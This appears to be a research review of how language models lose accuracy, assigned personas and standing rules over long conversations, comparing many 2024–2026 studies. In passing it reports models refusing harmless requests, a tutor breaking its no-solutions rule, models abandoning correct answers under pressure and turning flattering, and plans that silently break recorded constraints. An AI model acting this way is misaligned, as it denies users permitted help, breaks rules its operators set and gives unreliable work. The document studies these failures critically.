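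Between FULL and SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same problem were typically about 50 points apart. The paper concludes that models lose little aptitude in conversation and mainly become less reliable.

That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. On a task with right or wrong answers, a model scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on a problem whether it solves it in eight runs out of ten or in two. If conversation cut the success rate on every problem from ten in ten to four in ten, the measures would record no loss of aptitude. So the result means that models can still solve most of the problems on a good run, though they may do worse than before on an ordinary one.

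Reducing randomness did not fix this. Setting GPT-4o's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut its unreliability under FULL from 17.8 to 2.8. Under SHARDED, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Commercial models are not perfectly repeatable even at zero temperature, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

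### Where the conversations go wrong

Laban and colleagues blame four behaviours, the first of which is answering too soon. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. But the comparison does not control for the problem, and models may wait longer on some problems than on others.

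The second is building on earlier wrong answers instead of starting again. Final answers in SHARDED conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same problems in one message. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 under FULL, which suggests they still contained code from earlier guesses.

Models also make less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at each turn. At the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% were to documents from the second or third.

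The last is verbosity. On five of the six tasks, runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than runs with the longest. This comparison is better controlled because it ranks ten runs of the same problem by the same model. The suggested reason is that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. The list in the paper's introduction has wrong assumptions in place of the neglected middle.

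RECAP and SNOWBALL test how much of the lost performance repetition can recover. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with FULL, 59.1 with SHARDED, 65.3 with SNOWBALL and 76.6 with RECAP, so SNOWBALL recovered 18% of the loss and RECAP 52%. For GPT-4o-mini, SNOWBALL recovered 31% and RECAP 44%, although the paper puts SNOWBALL's recovery at 15–20%. RECAP is also hard to use because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

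The most informative comparison is between RECAP and CONCAT, which both include every shard in the last user message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 with CONCAT but 76.6 with RECAP, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 and 66.5. The main difference is that in RECAP, this message follows a conversation that includes the model's own earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues therefore suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, users ask the model to summarize everything they have told it and paste the summary into a new conversation.

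### From task success to personas and rules

These scores measure only whether the model completed the task. The tasks don't give the model a persona to keep, and nobody checks the intermediate replies for character, tone or obedience to a standing rule. The 39% therefore doesn't estimate persona drift or how often the algebra tutor would give away a solution.

The connection with constraints is closer, because each shard the user reveals becomes a requirement that the final answer must meet. A program that ignores the third shard has broken a constraint. However, the score does not show which shard the model missed, or whether it made a calculation mistake instead.

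The tutor's situation also differs because it has its complete rule from the start and does not need to guess. A seventh task, translating a ten-sentence document from German, suggests that this matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse when the user supplied two sentences at a time than when they received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translations intact, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Keeping a rule is closer to the translation task, since the tutor can check each reply against the rule without combining information from several turns.

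RECAP's result carries over best. Even when the latest message contains everything a model needs, the earlier conversation can make the model do worse. For the algebra tutor, this suggests that restating the rule at turn 30 may not fully undo the influence of earlier replies that broke it.

### What newer models do

Newer models still lose accuracy, but the loss varies more with the task. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, the loss was 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

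Users also change their minds, which the original experiment left out. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, take an existing test problem as the user's final request and invent a conversation that leads up to it. The user may leave out details and add them later, give a wrong detail and correct it, or begin with a related task and then switch. Because the conversation always ends at the existing problem, that problem's answer key still applies.

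Their main test used nine models and included two changes of each kind, for up to seven turns. On grade-school maths, GPT 5.1 fell from 98.0% to 82.0% and GPT 5.5 from 99.0% to 80.5%. They also tested the changes separately, with these results for GPT 5.5:

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
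| Two late details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two corrections | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

On maths and database queries, late details and corrections now lower scores only a little, and switching tasks lowers them the most. On search, late details alone lower scores by 19 points. The samples are small, with 100 problems for search and 50 for software repair, which may be why scores are higher for some combinations of these changes than for the same changes made separately.

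Switches cause trouble partly because the model loses track of the current request. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user now wanted, it answered correctly 98% of the time after two late details but only 82% after two switches. Stating the current request in full at each turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received a single message.

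Every model in these studies showed the gap on at least one task. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76% in both conditions on software repair, but it fell from 96.5% to 78.5% on maths and from 36% to 15% on search. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on software repair and three on database queries, but 16 on maths. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair in the full test. GPT 5.1, at least, failed mainly because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files. DeepSeek V3.2 was allowed 200, so its software repair score is not strictly comparable with the zeros.

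Google's Gemma-4-31B comes closest to an exception in a study of retrieval systems, which look up documents and pass them to the model before it answers. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split each of 750 multi-fact questions over several messages and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. When the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, models with retrieval lost an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7%. Gemma lost 0.7 points, although its results varied almost twice as much from run to run.

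Handa and Azad use CONCAT to separate the loss caused by rewording the question as shards from the effect of spreading those shards over turns. They credit an earlier test, MT-Eval, with also building single-turn counterparts to conversations. Averaged over their seven retrieval methods, the rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the shards over turns recovered about 0.6. The rewording hurt most where the system searched directly with the user's words. SHARDED had two advantages: the system could search several times, and the scoring counted the best answer from each conversation. Among conversations where both versions had found all the necessary documents, SHARDED still scored 11.6 points lower. Models evidently had trouble combining evidence from different turns, but the average loss alone would have been poor evidence of this.

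### Harder questions or a worse conversation

Real conversations are more natural than simulated ones, but their results are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected exchanges between patients and verified doctors on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. They asked five models the patients' questions in order, keeping each model's earlier answers in the history, and had GPT-4o grade the answers against the doctors'. Over 238 conversations, GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3.

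But the third question differs from the first, so this is not a paired test. As a control, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors'. If mistakes in those answers had caused the decline, scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell to 50.0, and Haiku's rose only to 50.8. They conclude that scores decline mostly because follow-up questions are harder.

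That is probably right, but the doctors' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so replacing GPT-5's answers with the doctors' in the control may have removed useful background as well as mistakes. A more direct test would be to rewrite each third question so that it stands alone and ask it in a new conversation.

The study also finds that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after a wrong one, but only 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one. Munnangi and Savage describe this as a cascade. As with the algebra tutor's lapses, though, the same pattern would appear if some cases were harder than others.

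### Lost ability or misread intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but dispute the reason, arguing that the model can still do the task but misreads what the user wants. Training rewards helpfulness, so guessing missing details is a sensible response to a vague request. If the model guesses that no snowballs melt and the user then adds another detail without objecting, the model may treat this as agreement.

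They express the idea with a formula:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C).

Here C is the conversation so far, I is what the user wants, R is the reply, and the sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known request, and the second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the second factor is the weak one, and that larger models and better training alone can't fix it, because the user has left out information and the model assumes the user means what an average user would. As support, they cite a constant loss of about 60% across the models in the original study, but that appears to be the share of the score those models kept, since they lost about 39%.

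The experiment used the four tasks with right or wrong answers and revealed the shards in a logical order. GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 with SHARDED and 91.1 with FULL. The FULL figure is the average of its four task scores, though the paper prints 92.7. The experiment then added a Mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which a separate Assistant answers.

Another model wrote the Mediator's short list of rules by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages for the same problems. It used five problems per task, which the researchers then removed from the test. With the Mediator, GPT-5.2 reached 72.6, GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6 to 73.9, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking rose from 60.8 to 81.9. Each model recovered 57% to 62% of its loss. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised its score only to 54.7, and a memory system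 that retrieves facts about the user raised it only to 56.5, so helping the model remember was not enough.

The remedy works, but that does not establish the cause. The Assistant sees only the rewritten request, so the Mediator also removes the model's own earlier attempts. Its rules include taking details only from the user and ignoring the AI's responses. If the earlier attempts were causing the errors, removing them would help in the same way. The formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the conversation affects the reply only through what the model believes the user wants. In RECAP, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still did worse after the user had restated every requirement, which is evidence against that assumption.

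The CONCAT results settle part of the dispute. Models kept about 95% of their score when they received the same shards in one message, so by the last turn the user has supplied enough information for most of the problems. Missing information can therefore explain a wrong guess at turn 2 but not a wrong final answer. However, CONCAT removes the model's earlier replies and adds an instruction to consider every bullet point, so it can't show whether the model fails because it misreads how the pieces fit together or because it relies on its old answers. Liu and colleagues report no CONCAT condition for the newer models they tested, so their results also don't show how much of those models' loss came from rewording.

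Some indirect evidence supports their view. On maths problems from the same source, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6 with SHARDED in their experiment, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 scored 96% or more when Tack and colleagues' user added details late. That user introduced new details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which show that the earlier request was incomplete. But Tack and colleagues' conversations also had fewer turns, and the models were different.

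Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the Assistant the Mediator's rewritten request but leaving the old conversation in place. They could also change the model's earlier replies and keep the user's messages as they are, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does with the same kind of sharded conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own single-turn behaviour makes this kind of failure "largely closeable", so the claim that training alone can't close the gap already looks too strong.

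## Persona fidelity in long scripted dialogues

The split tasks did not assign the model a character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) assigned characters to seven models and ran conversations of just over 100 turns with them. The models gradually reverted from these characters to their default persona.

### The same questions after ten lengths of history

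The models were Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion), Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the conceited hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, a spaceship computer that turns on its crew. The system prompt described the character and instructed the model not to reveal that it was an AI. As a baseline, each model also held the same conversations without a persona.

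The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance. In persona-directed dialogues, the user asks 102 interview questions, such as what the character's favourite book is. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user makes 102 everyday requests that real people had sent to chat models, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The model writes every reply, so its lapses stay in the conversation history. Each model produced 36 conversations, one for each combination of character (eight plus a baseline), kind of dialogue (two) and question order (two).

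To measure the effect of length, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each conversation off at ten points, about 11 turns apart, from an empty history to the full dialogue. At each point they asked the model the same test questions, one at a time, without keeping the answers in the conversation. Gemma as Lestat, for example, answered the same 450 safety questions with no history, after 11 turns, after 22, and so on. Because the questions never change, any change in score has to come from the history, whereas in *ThReadMed-QA* the patients' follow-up questions may have been harder than their first ones. The method also saves a great deal of computing, because one long conversation is reused for hundreds of test questions.

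A longer history also contains more topics and more of the model's own lapses, though, so this design can't show whether the length, the topics or the lapses cause the decline.

There are five sets of test questions. A 44-question interview measures personality, and a second set has 129 to 272 questions about each character's background and expertise. A third has 310 general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary. IFBench has 294 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as using four different conjunctions. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python script.

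An LLM judge also rated each reply in the dialogues from 1 to 5 for style, in-character consistency, and knowledge of the character's background. A model loses points for consistency if it mentions that it is a language model. These ratings are less well controlled than the other scores because the replies at turn 10 and turn 90 answer different questions. Asking the questions in two shuffled orders only partly corrects for this.

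### How the characters faded

All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on. In goal-oriented dialogues they were significantly below their starting level by turn 7 and never recovered. In interviews the fall became significant only in the last turns.

The controlled tests consistently show that fidelity falls. The models' personality scores moved away from their characters' known traits and towards those of the baseline. The judge also compared the models' answers to questions about the character with reference answers, and the models' answers won less often at every later point in the dialogue than with no history.

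Like the tutor's rule, the description of the character was still in the input when the model stopped following it, so the context window limit did not cause any of these failures. The longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and every context window held at least 131,000. The larger Nemotron model came closest to its limit, using 96,000 of 131,000 tokens.

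Luz de Araujo and colleagues also looked for combinations of words that distinguish replies with a persona from replies without one (the baseline). When Gemini played Gaston, the persona patterns included "Gaston" together with "fights", while the baseline patterns included "As an AI". As the history grew, the persona replies contained fewer of the characters' patterns and more of the baseline's. A new search of the replies that followed the full dialogues found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than a search of replies with no history (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). This figure counts patterns, so it doesn't measure how much of the character was lost.

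The rise in baseline patterns is the best evidence that models return to their default persona. A model that had merely become confused would stop boasting like Gaston, but it would not start describing itself as an AI. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing history dilutes the character description until habits from training outweigh it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the default persona can drift too, especially in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

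A character fades faster during everyday tasks than during interviews, perhaps because each request pulls the model towards plain helpfulness. The difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues of equal length in tokens. A request for a shortbread recipe also gives the model fewer chances to show Gaston's character, which would lower his ratings even if the model could still play him as well as before. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it should produce a gap from the first turn, and the gap became significant only at turn 14.

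The same test questions followed both kinds of dialogue. Personality scores were closer to the baseline after tasks than after interviews, but their distance from the character's true traits mostly did not differ, and neither did scores on questions about the character. The difference between tasks and interviews is therefore probably smaller than the dialogue ratings suggest.

Shorter conversations also suggest that the topic affects how well a model keeps its persona. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play students with symptoms of ADHD for nine turns, while three LLM judges rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 36. For students with strong symptoms, the rating fell by 4.0 points when another model, playing a friend, chatted freely about the school day. It fell by only 0.1 when the student answered fixed questions that repeatedly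 covered lectures, group work and homework. Both kinds of conversation had the same number of turns, so length alone cannot explain the larger fall. The researchers caution that the free conversations may simply have moved away from situations where symptoms would show.

### When better scores mean a lost persona

Models with a persona generally did worse than the baseline on both general instructions and IFBench. They were also more likely to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

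As the interviews went on, performance on general instructions rose to the baseline's level. In goal-oriented dialogues, it rose at first and then fell, and the baseline's performance did the same. Refusals of harmful requests increased until they matched or exceeded the baseline's. For example, with no prior dialogue, Gemma 3 27B playing the vampire Lestat answered in character when asked about causing pain, but it refused the same question outright after 102 turns.

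The model more likely became more accurate and safer because it was losing the persona, which had been lowering both scores, than because it improved with practice. The scores for the characters fell over the same stretch. Luz de Araujo and colleagues make a similar point about a Socratic tutor that slips into direct explanations, much as the algebra tutor did. To tell a real improvement from a lost persona, a tester needs a persona score and a baseline at the same turn. In a real improvement, accuracy would rise while fidelity stayed steady.

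The evidence for these gains is stronger for refusals than for general instructions. One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on each test set it graded and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.96 on refusals, so the rise in refusals is well measured. On general instructions it was only 0.12, and the judge and the researcher chose the same answer 58% of the time, when random guessing would give about 50%. IFBench, which is scored without a judge, confirms that a persona lowers accuracy, but most of its scores did not differ significantly from those with no dialogue history.

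Refusals also do not always indicate the default persona. Models refused more harmless requests as interviews went on, but fewer as goal-oriented dialogues went on. After 102 turns as the witty teenager Juno MacGuff, Gemini refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying that Juno was not some Disney character's personal assistant. The refusal was unnecessary but in character. The baseline answered that Minnie lives in the world of Disney cartoons.

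### Whether larger models drift more or less

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, concluded that larger models drift more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lose less of their character. The two studies differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | Choi and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
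| Models | Nine, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Seven: three families in two sizes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Persona | None in the comparison of sizes | Eight fictional characters |
| Conversation partner | A copy of the same model | A fixed list of user messages |
| Length | 36 personal themes | 102 turns |
| Sign of drift | Questionnaire answers change during the conversation | Replies match the assigned character less well |
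| Larger models | More drift | Less drift |

Choi and colleagues took their 36 themes from a psychological study in which strangers grow close by discussing their lives. Two copies of a model answered each theme in turn, and completed 14 questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. The questionnaires produced 40 scores for traits such as extraversion, attachment anxiety and empathy. A score counted as stable if statistical tests found no significant change between the three points. Llama 3.1 was stable on 23 scores at 8 billion parameters, on 6 at 70 billion and on 7 at 405 billion. The smaller version of Mixtral was stable on 27 scores and the larger on 19. For Qwen 2, the figures were 20 and 16.

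These counts don't show that the small models were better at keeping a character. When a theme asked for a childhood memory or a regret, small models tended to answer that they were an AI and explain the concept. Large models invented a past for themselves. The invented details became part of the conversation history, and later answers built on them. A model that keeps repeating that it has no childhood has a very stable identity, but if it were assigned the role of Gaston, it would get the lowest possible rating for staying in character.

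The statistics may also make small models look steadier than they are. A lack of significant change can mean that the answers were steady, or that they varied so much between conversations that 20 were too few to reveal a trend.

In a second test, Choi and colleagues did assign personas, but only to GPT-4o and the largest Llama. GPT-4o had 5 stable scores without a persona, 2 with an outgoing, goal-oriented persona, and 6 with an emotionally sensitive one. Llama had 7, 16 and 10, respectively. A persona therefore helped Llama much more than GPT-4o. Since no small model received a persona, the test can't show how a model's size affects its ability to keep one.

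The 2026 result is more direct evidence on that question, although its measure of size is crude. The regression uses three levels: the smaller model in each family, the larger one, and Gemini, whose size Google has not disclosed. Each step up reduced the drop in win rate on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points. Part of this may reflect some other advantage that Gemini has, but larger models within a family also tended to lose less. Even the largest lost a significant amount.

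So the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Larger models seem better at keeping a character they are given. When they aren't given one, they are also more likely to invent one, and an invented character has no assigned description to keep it consistent.

### When the partner is another model

The 2024 study paired large models with large partners, so its comparison of sizes changed both speakers at once. A small model that declined to invent memories gave its partner none to build on, while a large model supplied new ones at every theme.

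Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, show how much the conversation partner can matter. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and style.

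Debates between copies of the same model began in much the same region whichever model was used, but each model's debates tended to end in a region of their own. This also happened when the speakers had neutral roles and when the researchers repeated selected debates. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractors. Reaching one resembles returning to a default persona, except that here the default includes habits of debate as well as an assistant's manner.

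When different models debated each other, their last replies were on average 24% closer together than the last replies from their separate debates with copies. The movement was unequal. For model A debating model B, the measure of pull is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

Here s_A and s_B are where each model finishes when it debates its copy, and m is where A finishes when it debates B. An α of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and an α of 1 means it has moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku also pulled every partner more than the partner pulled it.

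These figures probably overstate the influence. A model does not finish in the same place each time it debates its copy, so s_A partly reflects chance variation. Neither s_B nor a new debate shares that variation, so the new endpoint will tend to lie some way along the line from s_A to s_B even if the partner has no effect. Models also moved off the line by about 0.8 of its length. If all of that were ordinary variation between debates, α would be about 0.4 with no influence. Haiku's α is below this, and GPT-4.1 nano's is well above it.

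The content of the debates is better evidence. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Some models also abandoned their assigned side. GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance.

In any study where two models talk to each other, the effect of length is hard to isolate. Each turn makes the history longer, but it also gives the model more of its partner's style to imitate, and the partner is changing too. Ko and Geiping's debates all had the same length, so the differences between partners can't come from length. An experiment that only follows one pair from turn 1 to turn 20 can't compare partners this way. A scripted user avoids the problem but never reacts to what the model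 writes.

The format of the transcript can add to the confusion. In *SPASM* (Luo and Guy Laban, 2026), one model plays a client with a problem and another responds. With ordinary role labels, the client often began to act as the adviser. In its second message, one client who was overwhelmed by financial planning asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget?" Human readers found this behaviour, called echoing, in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. When the researchers relabelled the history so that each model could tell its own messages from its partner's, the readers found none. Some apparent persona drift may come from a model losing track of which speaker it is.

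### What probes and judges can miss

To measure drift without disturbing the conversation, Luo and Laban adapted a method from Kenneth Li and colleagues' work on instruction drift (2024). Before the conversation, they ask the client three questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. At set turns, they copy the history so far, ask the same questions in the copy, and throw the copy away. The questions and answers never enter the real dialogue, so they can't remind the model of its persona. The drift score is

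drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t)),

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into an embedding. Identical answers score 0, and larger values mean that the answers have moved apart.

The reference point is the model's first answer, not the persona description. A model that misreads its persona from the start and never changes will score 0. A client that has learned something from the conversation may score higher, even though its persona is intact. The probe, one of three consistency scores used by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoids the first problem by checking answers against the persona.

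Both kinds of probe have a deeper weakness because a direct question prompts the model to consult its persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had their simulated students complete a questionnaire about their own symptoms in a separate copy of the conversation. Over the free conversations, the visible symptoms of the strongly affected students fell by 4.0 points, while their self-reports changed by 0.1. The models could still describe the student accurately, but their replies showed the student's symptoms less strongly.

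This also limits what we can conclude from the most favourable result for long role play. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters of 40 stories, starting mid-plot. In interviews held in separate copies, average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, and the median change over a story was zero. The system kept each character's goals and memories up to date, which may have helped.

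The researchers then revisited 3,846 decisions with the persona removed, leaving the character's name, location and memories. In fewer than one in five decisions, the persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted while keeping the action within what the persona called for. In about one in six, the model without a persona held back where the character would have pressed on. A model can therefore keep its persona in every interview while its default behavior still shapes much of what the character does.

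Judges can also miss real errors and report false ones. In the long scripted dialogues, the judge read only one user message and one reply at a time, so it could not detect that Lestat had contradicted something he had told the interviewer 40 turns earlier. In *SPASM*, an LLM judge reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, although human readers found none in them. A researcher who relied on that judge would have wrongly concluded that relabelling had not solved the problem.

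Fictional characters are convenient test personas because people broadly agree on what they are like. But a model was trained on a lot of text about Gaston and can use it to fill in a short description, which it can't do for an invented patient or a particular school's tutor. Drift is also easier to see in characters with strong voices, and refusals have more room to rise when the character is a villain. The effects may differ in size for quieter personas.

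Newer models still lose such personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play students with moderate or strong ADHD, each talking to a friend for 14 turns. On a scale of visible symptoms from 0 to 54, the average score fell from 27.5 over the first two turns to 7.6 over the last two. According to the fitted trend, about 8 of those 20 points were lost by turn 4, and the score kept falling until the end.

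Dongre and colleagues reported that drift levels off. Leins and colleagues point out that the two studies measure different things. They add that a customer-service agent may keep bringing up the simulated customer's goal, whereas the friend in their own study did not restate the student's persona. A score that cannot go below zero must level off eventually, but by then little of the student's persona may remain.

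Repeating the full persona three times raised the final score from 7.6 to 13.2. The most effective remedy used a separate model that compared recent ratings with the opening ones and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed. With it, the final score was 18.9, and the decline after turn 4 was 87% slower than without help. That comparison somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges later rated.

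## Rules and answers that are kept at first and lost later

Rules are easier to track through a conversation than personas, because a program can often detect when a reply breaks a rule. An early test, *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), gave 11 models an instruction in the first message that applied to the whole conversation, such as avoiding commas or replying in JSON, a format for structured data. A program checked the replies over ten turns. Every model except GPT-4 had trouble following the instruction as the conversation moved further from it.

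Distance was only part of the cause. Kwan and colleagues also replaced each model's earlier replies with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. The first message was still the same number of turns back, but Mixtral-8x7B's score on tasks that depend on that message rose from 3.2 to 7.1 out of 10, and Vicuna-13B's rose from 4.6 to 7.3. We can't tell from this comparison whether the better replies helped by removing earlier lapses or by giving the model good examples to copy.

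Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS-Bench*, studied distance with live text commentary on basketball and ice hockey games, in conversations of about 33 turns. On questions about the first quarter of a game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 88.1 right after that quarter and 61.5 after the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro slipped only from 91.3 to 88.0. They also supplied the same commentary either in one message or over 20 turns:

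| Model | One message | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| o1 | 81.4 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 42.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 33.1 |

Most models did worse over 20 turns, though often by only a few points. The model o1 lost 18 points, which can't be due to the amount of text, because the text was the same.

These questions are about facts from the game, so they test recall rather than whether the model follows rules. Another part of the test includes a standing rule. The model must put one tag on its first, fifth and ninth replies, another on its third and seventh, and none on even-numbered replies, continuing the pattern to the end. On the tasks with such formatting rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 65.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 43.3. A rule about numbered replies can't be tested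 in a single message, so these scores don't show how much the conversation itself affected the results.

### Four ways to lose a requirement

A broken rule can look the same in a transcript whatever the cause. There are at least four possibilities:

| What happens | Example | How a tester could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The model forgets the requirement | Bob can't work on Tuesdays. Five messages later, while moving someone else's shift, the model puts Bob on Tuesday. | The model can't state the rule when asked. |
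| A newer request outweighs it | A researcher sets a budget and later asks for a more ambitious study. The new plan costs too much. | The model can state the rule, and keeps it if the user only says "continue". |
| Another change breaks it as a side effect | A programmer asks for input checks, and the new checks reject inputs that the program used to handle correctly. | Old tests fail after a change that should not have affected them. |
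| The model gives it up under pressure | A patient keeps suggesting other illnesses, and the model abandons the correct diagnosis. | The model keeps its answer when nobody questions it. |

The conversations in the tests below are short enough that the requirement stays in the model's input, so forgetting means failing to use text that is still there. One lapse can also fit several rows. For example, when the algebra tutor gives a tired student the solution, it has yielded to pressure and also followed a request newer than the school's rule.

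### Consistent records, wrong answers

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) uses a case like Bob's to describe an easily missed error. Its test, DRIFT-Bench, has 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and logic grids. Each puzzle lasts four to ten turns. In each turn, the model receives one to three new constraints and must return a complete plan.

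The system records the constraints in a list called a ledger. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then checks the ledger and the model's plan. If the constraints can't all hold, Kawada calls this a contradiction. If they can, but the plan breaks one, the error is "satisfiable drift". In Bob's case, the ledger correctly lists that he is not on Tuesday, and no other constraint conflicts with that, but the plan puts him there anyway. A user who asked for the constraints so far would get an accurate list, and software that checked only the ledger would find no error.

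In one version of the test, the system flagged errors to the model and allowed up to two more attempts. Between 98% and 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. Kawada concludes that after such feedback, models rarely contradict themselves but still forget.

Contradictions were rare in large part because the puzzle generator adds a constraint only if it is compatible with all the earlier ones, so an accurate ledger can never be contradictory. They were also rare before the feedback could have removed them. Across first attempts and retries, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced a contradictory ledger 4 times and a plan that broke the ledger 6,255 times.

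Forgetting probably doesn't explain the broken plans either. If it were the main problem, putting the ledger in the prompt should help, but this raised accuracy by two or three points for two models and lowered it by about as much for the other two. With feedback, gpt-oss-120b solved 87% of scheduling turns but only 36% of seating turns, although the scheduling puzzles ended with slightly more constraints. The model may have had every constraint available but failed to find a seating plan that met them all.

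The results by turn have the same problem. With feedback, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth, but the puzzle at the tenth turn has many more constraints. Giving the model all the constraints in one message, like CONCAT in the experiments with split tasks, would show how much of the fall comes from the conversation.

### When a newer request wins

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, directly tested whether models still had access to the rules, using a test with the confusingly similar name DriftBench. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample size. Over six turns, the user either said "Continue." or asked for improvements, such as a more novel idea or one more component. After each of the first five turns,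 Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the constraints.

The models could nearly always do so. In the last of these checks, every answer that did not hit a length limit scored at least 80% for accuracy. Yet after requests for improvement, some of every model's final proposals stretched or broke a constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

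These rates depend heavily on the threshold, since one slightly stretched constraint is enough for a proposal to count as a failure. By Opus's scoring, Llama's proposals missed 15% of their constraints on average, and GPT-5.4's missed 4%. The rates also include failures that occur without pressure. When Kruthof had Opus score every turn for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 42% of its proposals already fell short at the first turn. The share rose to 79% at the second turn and 87% by the fifth.

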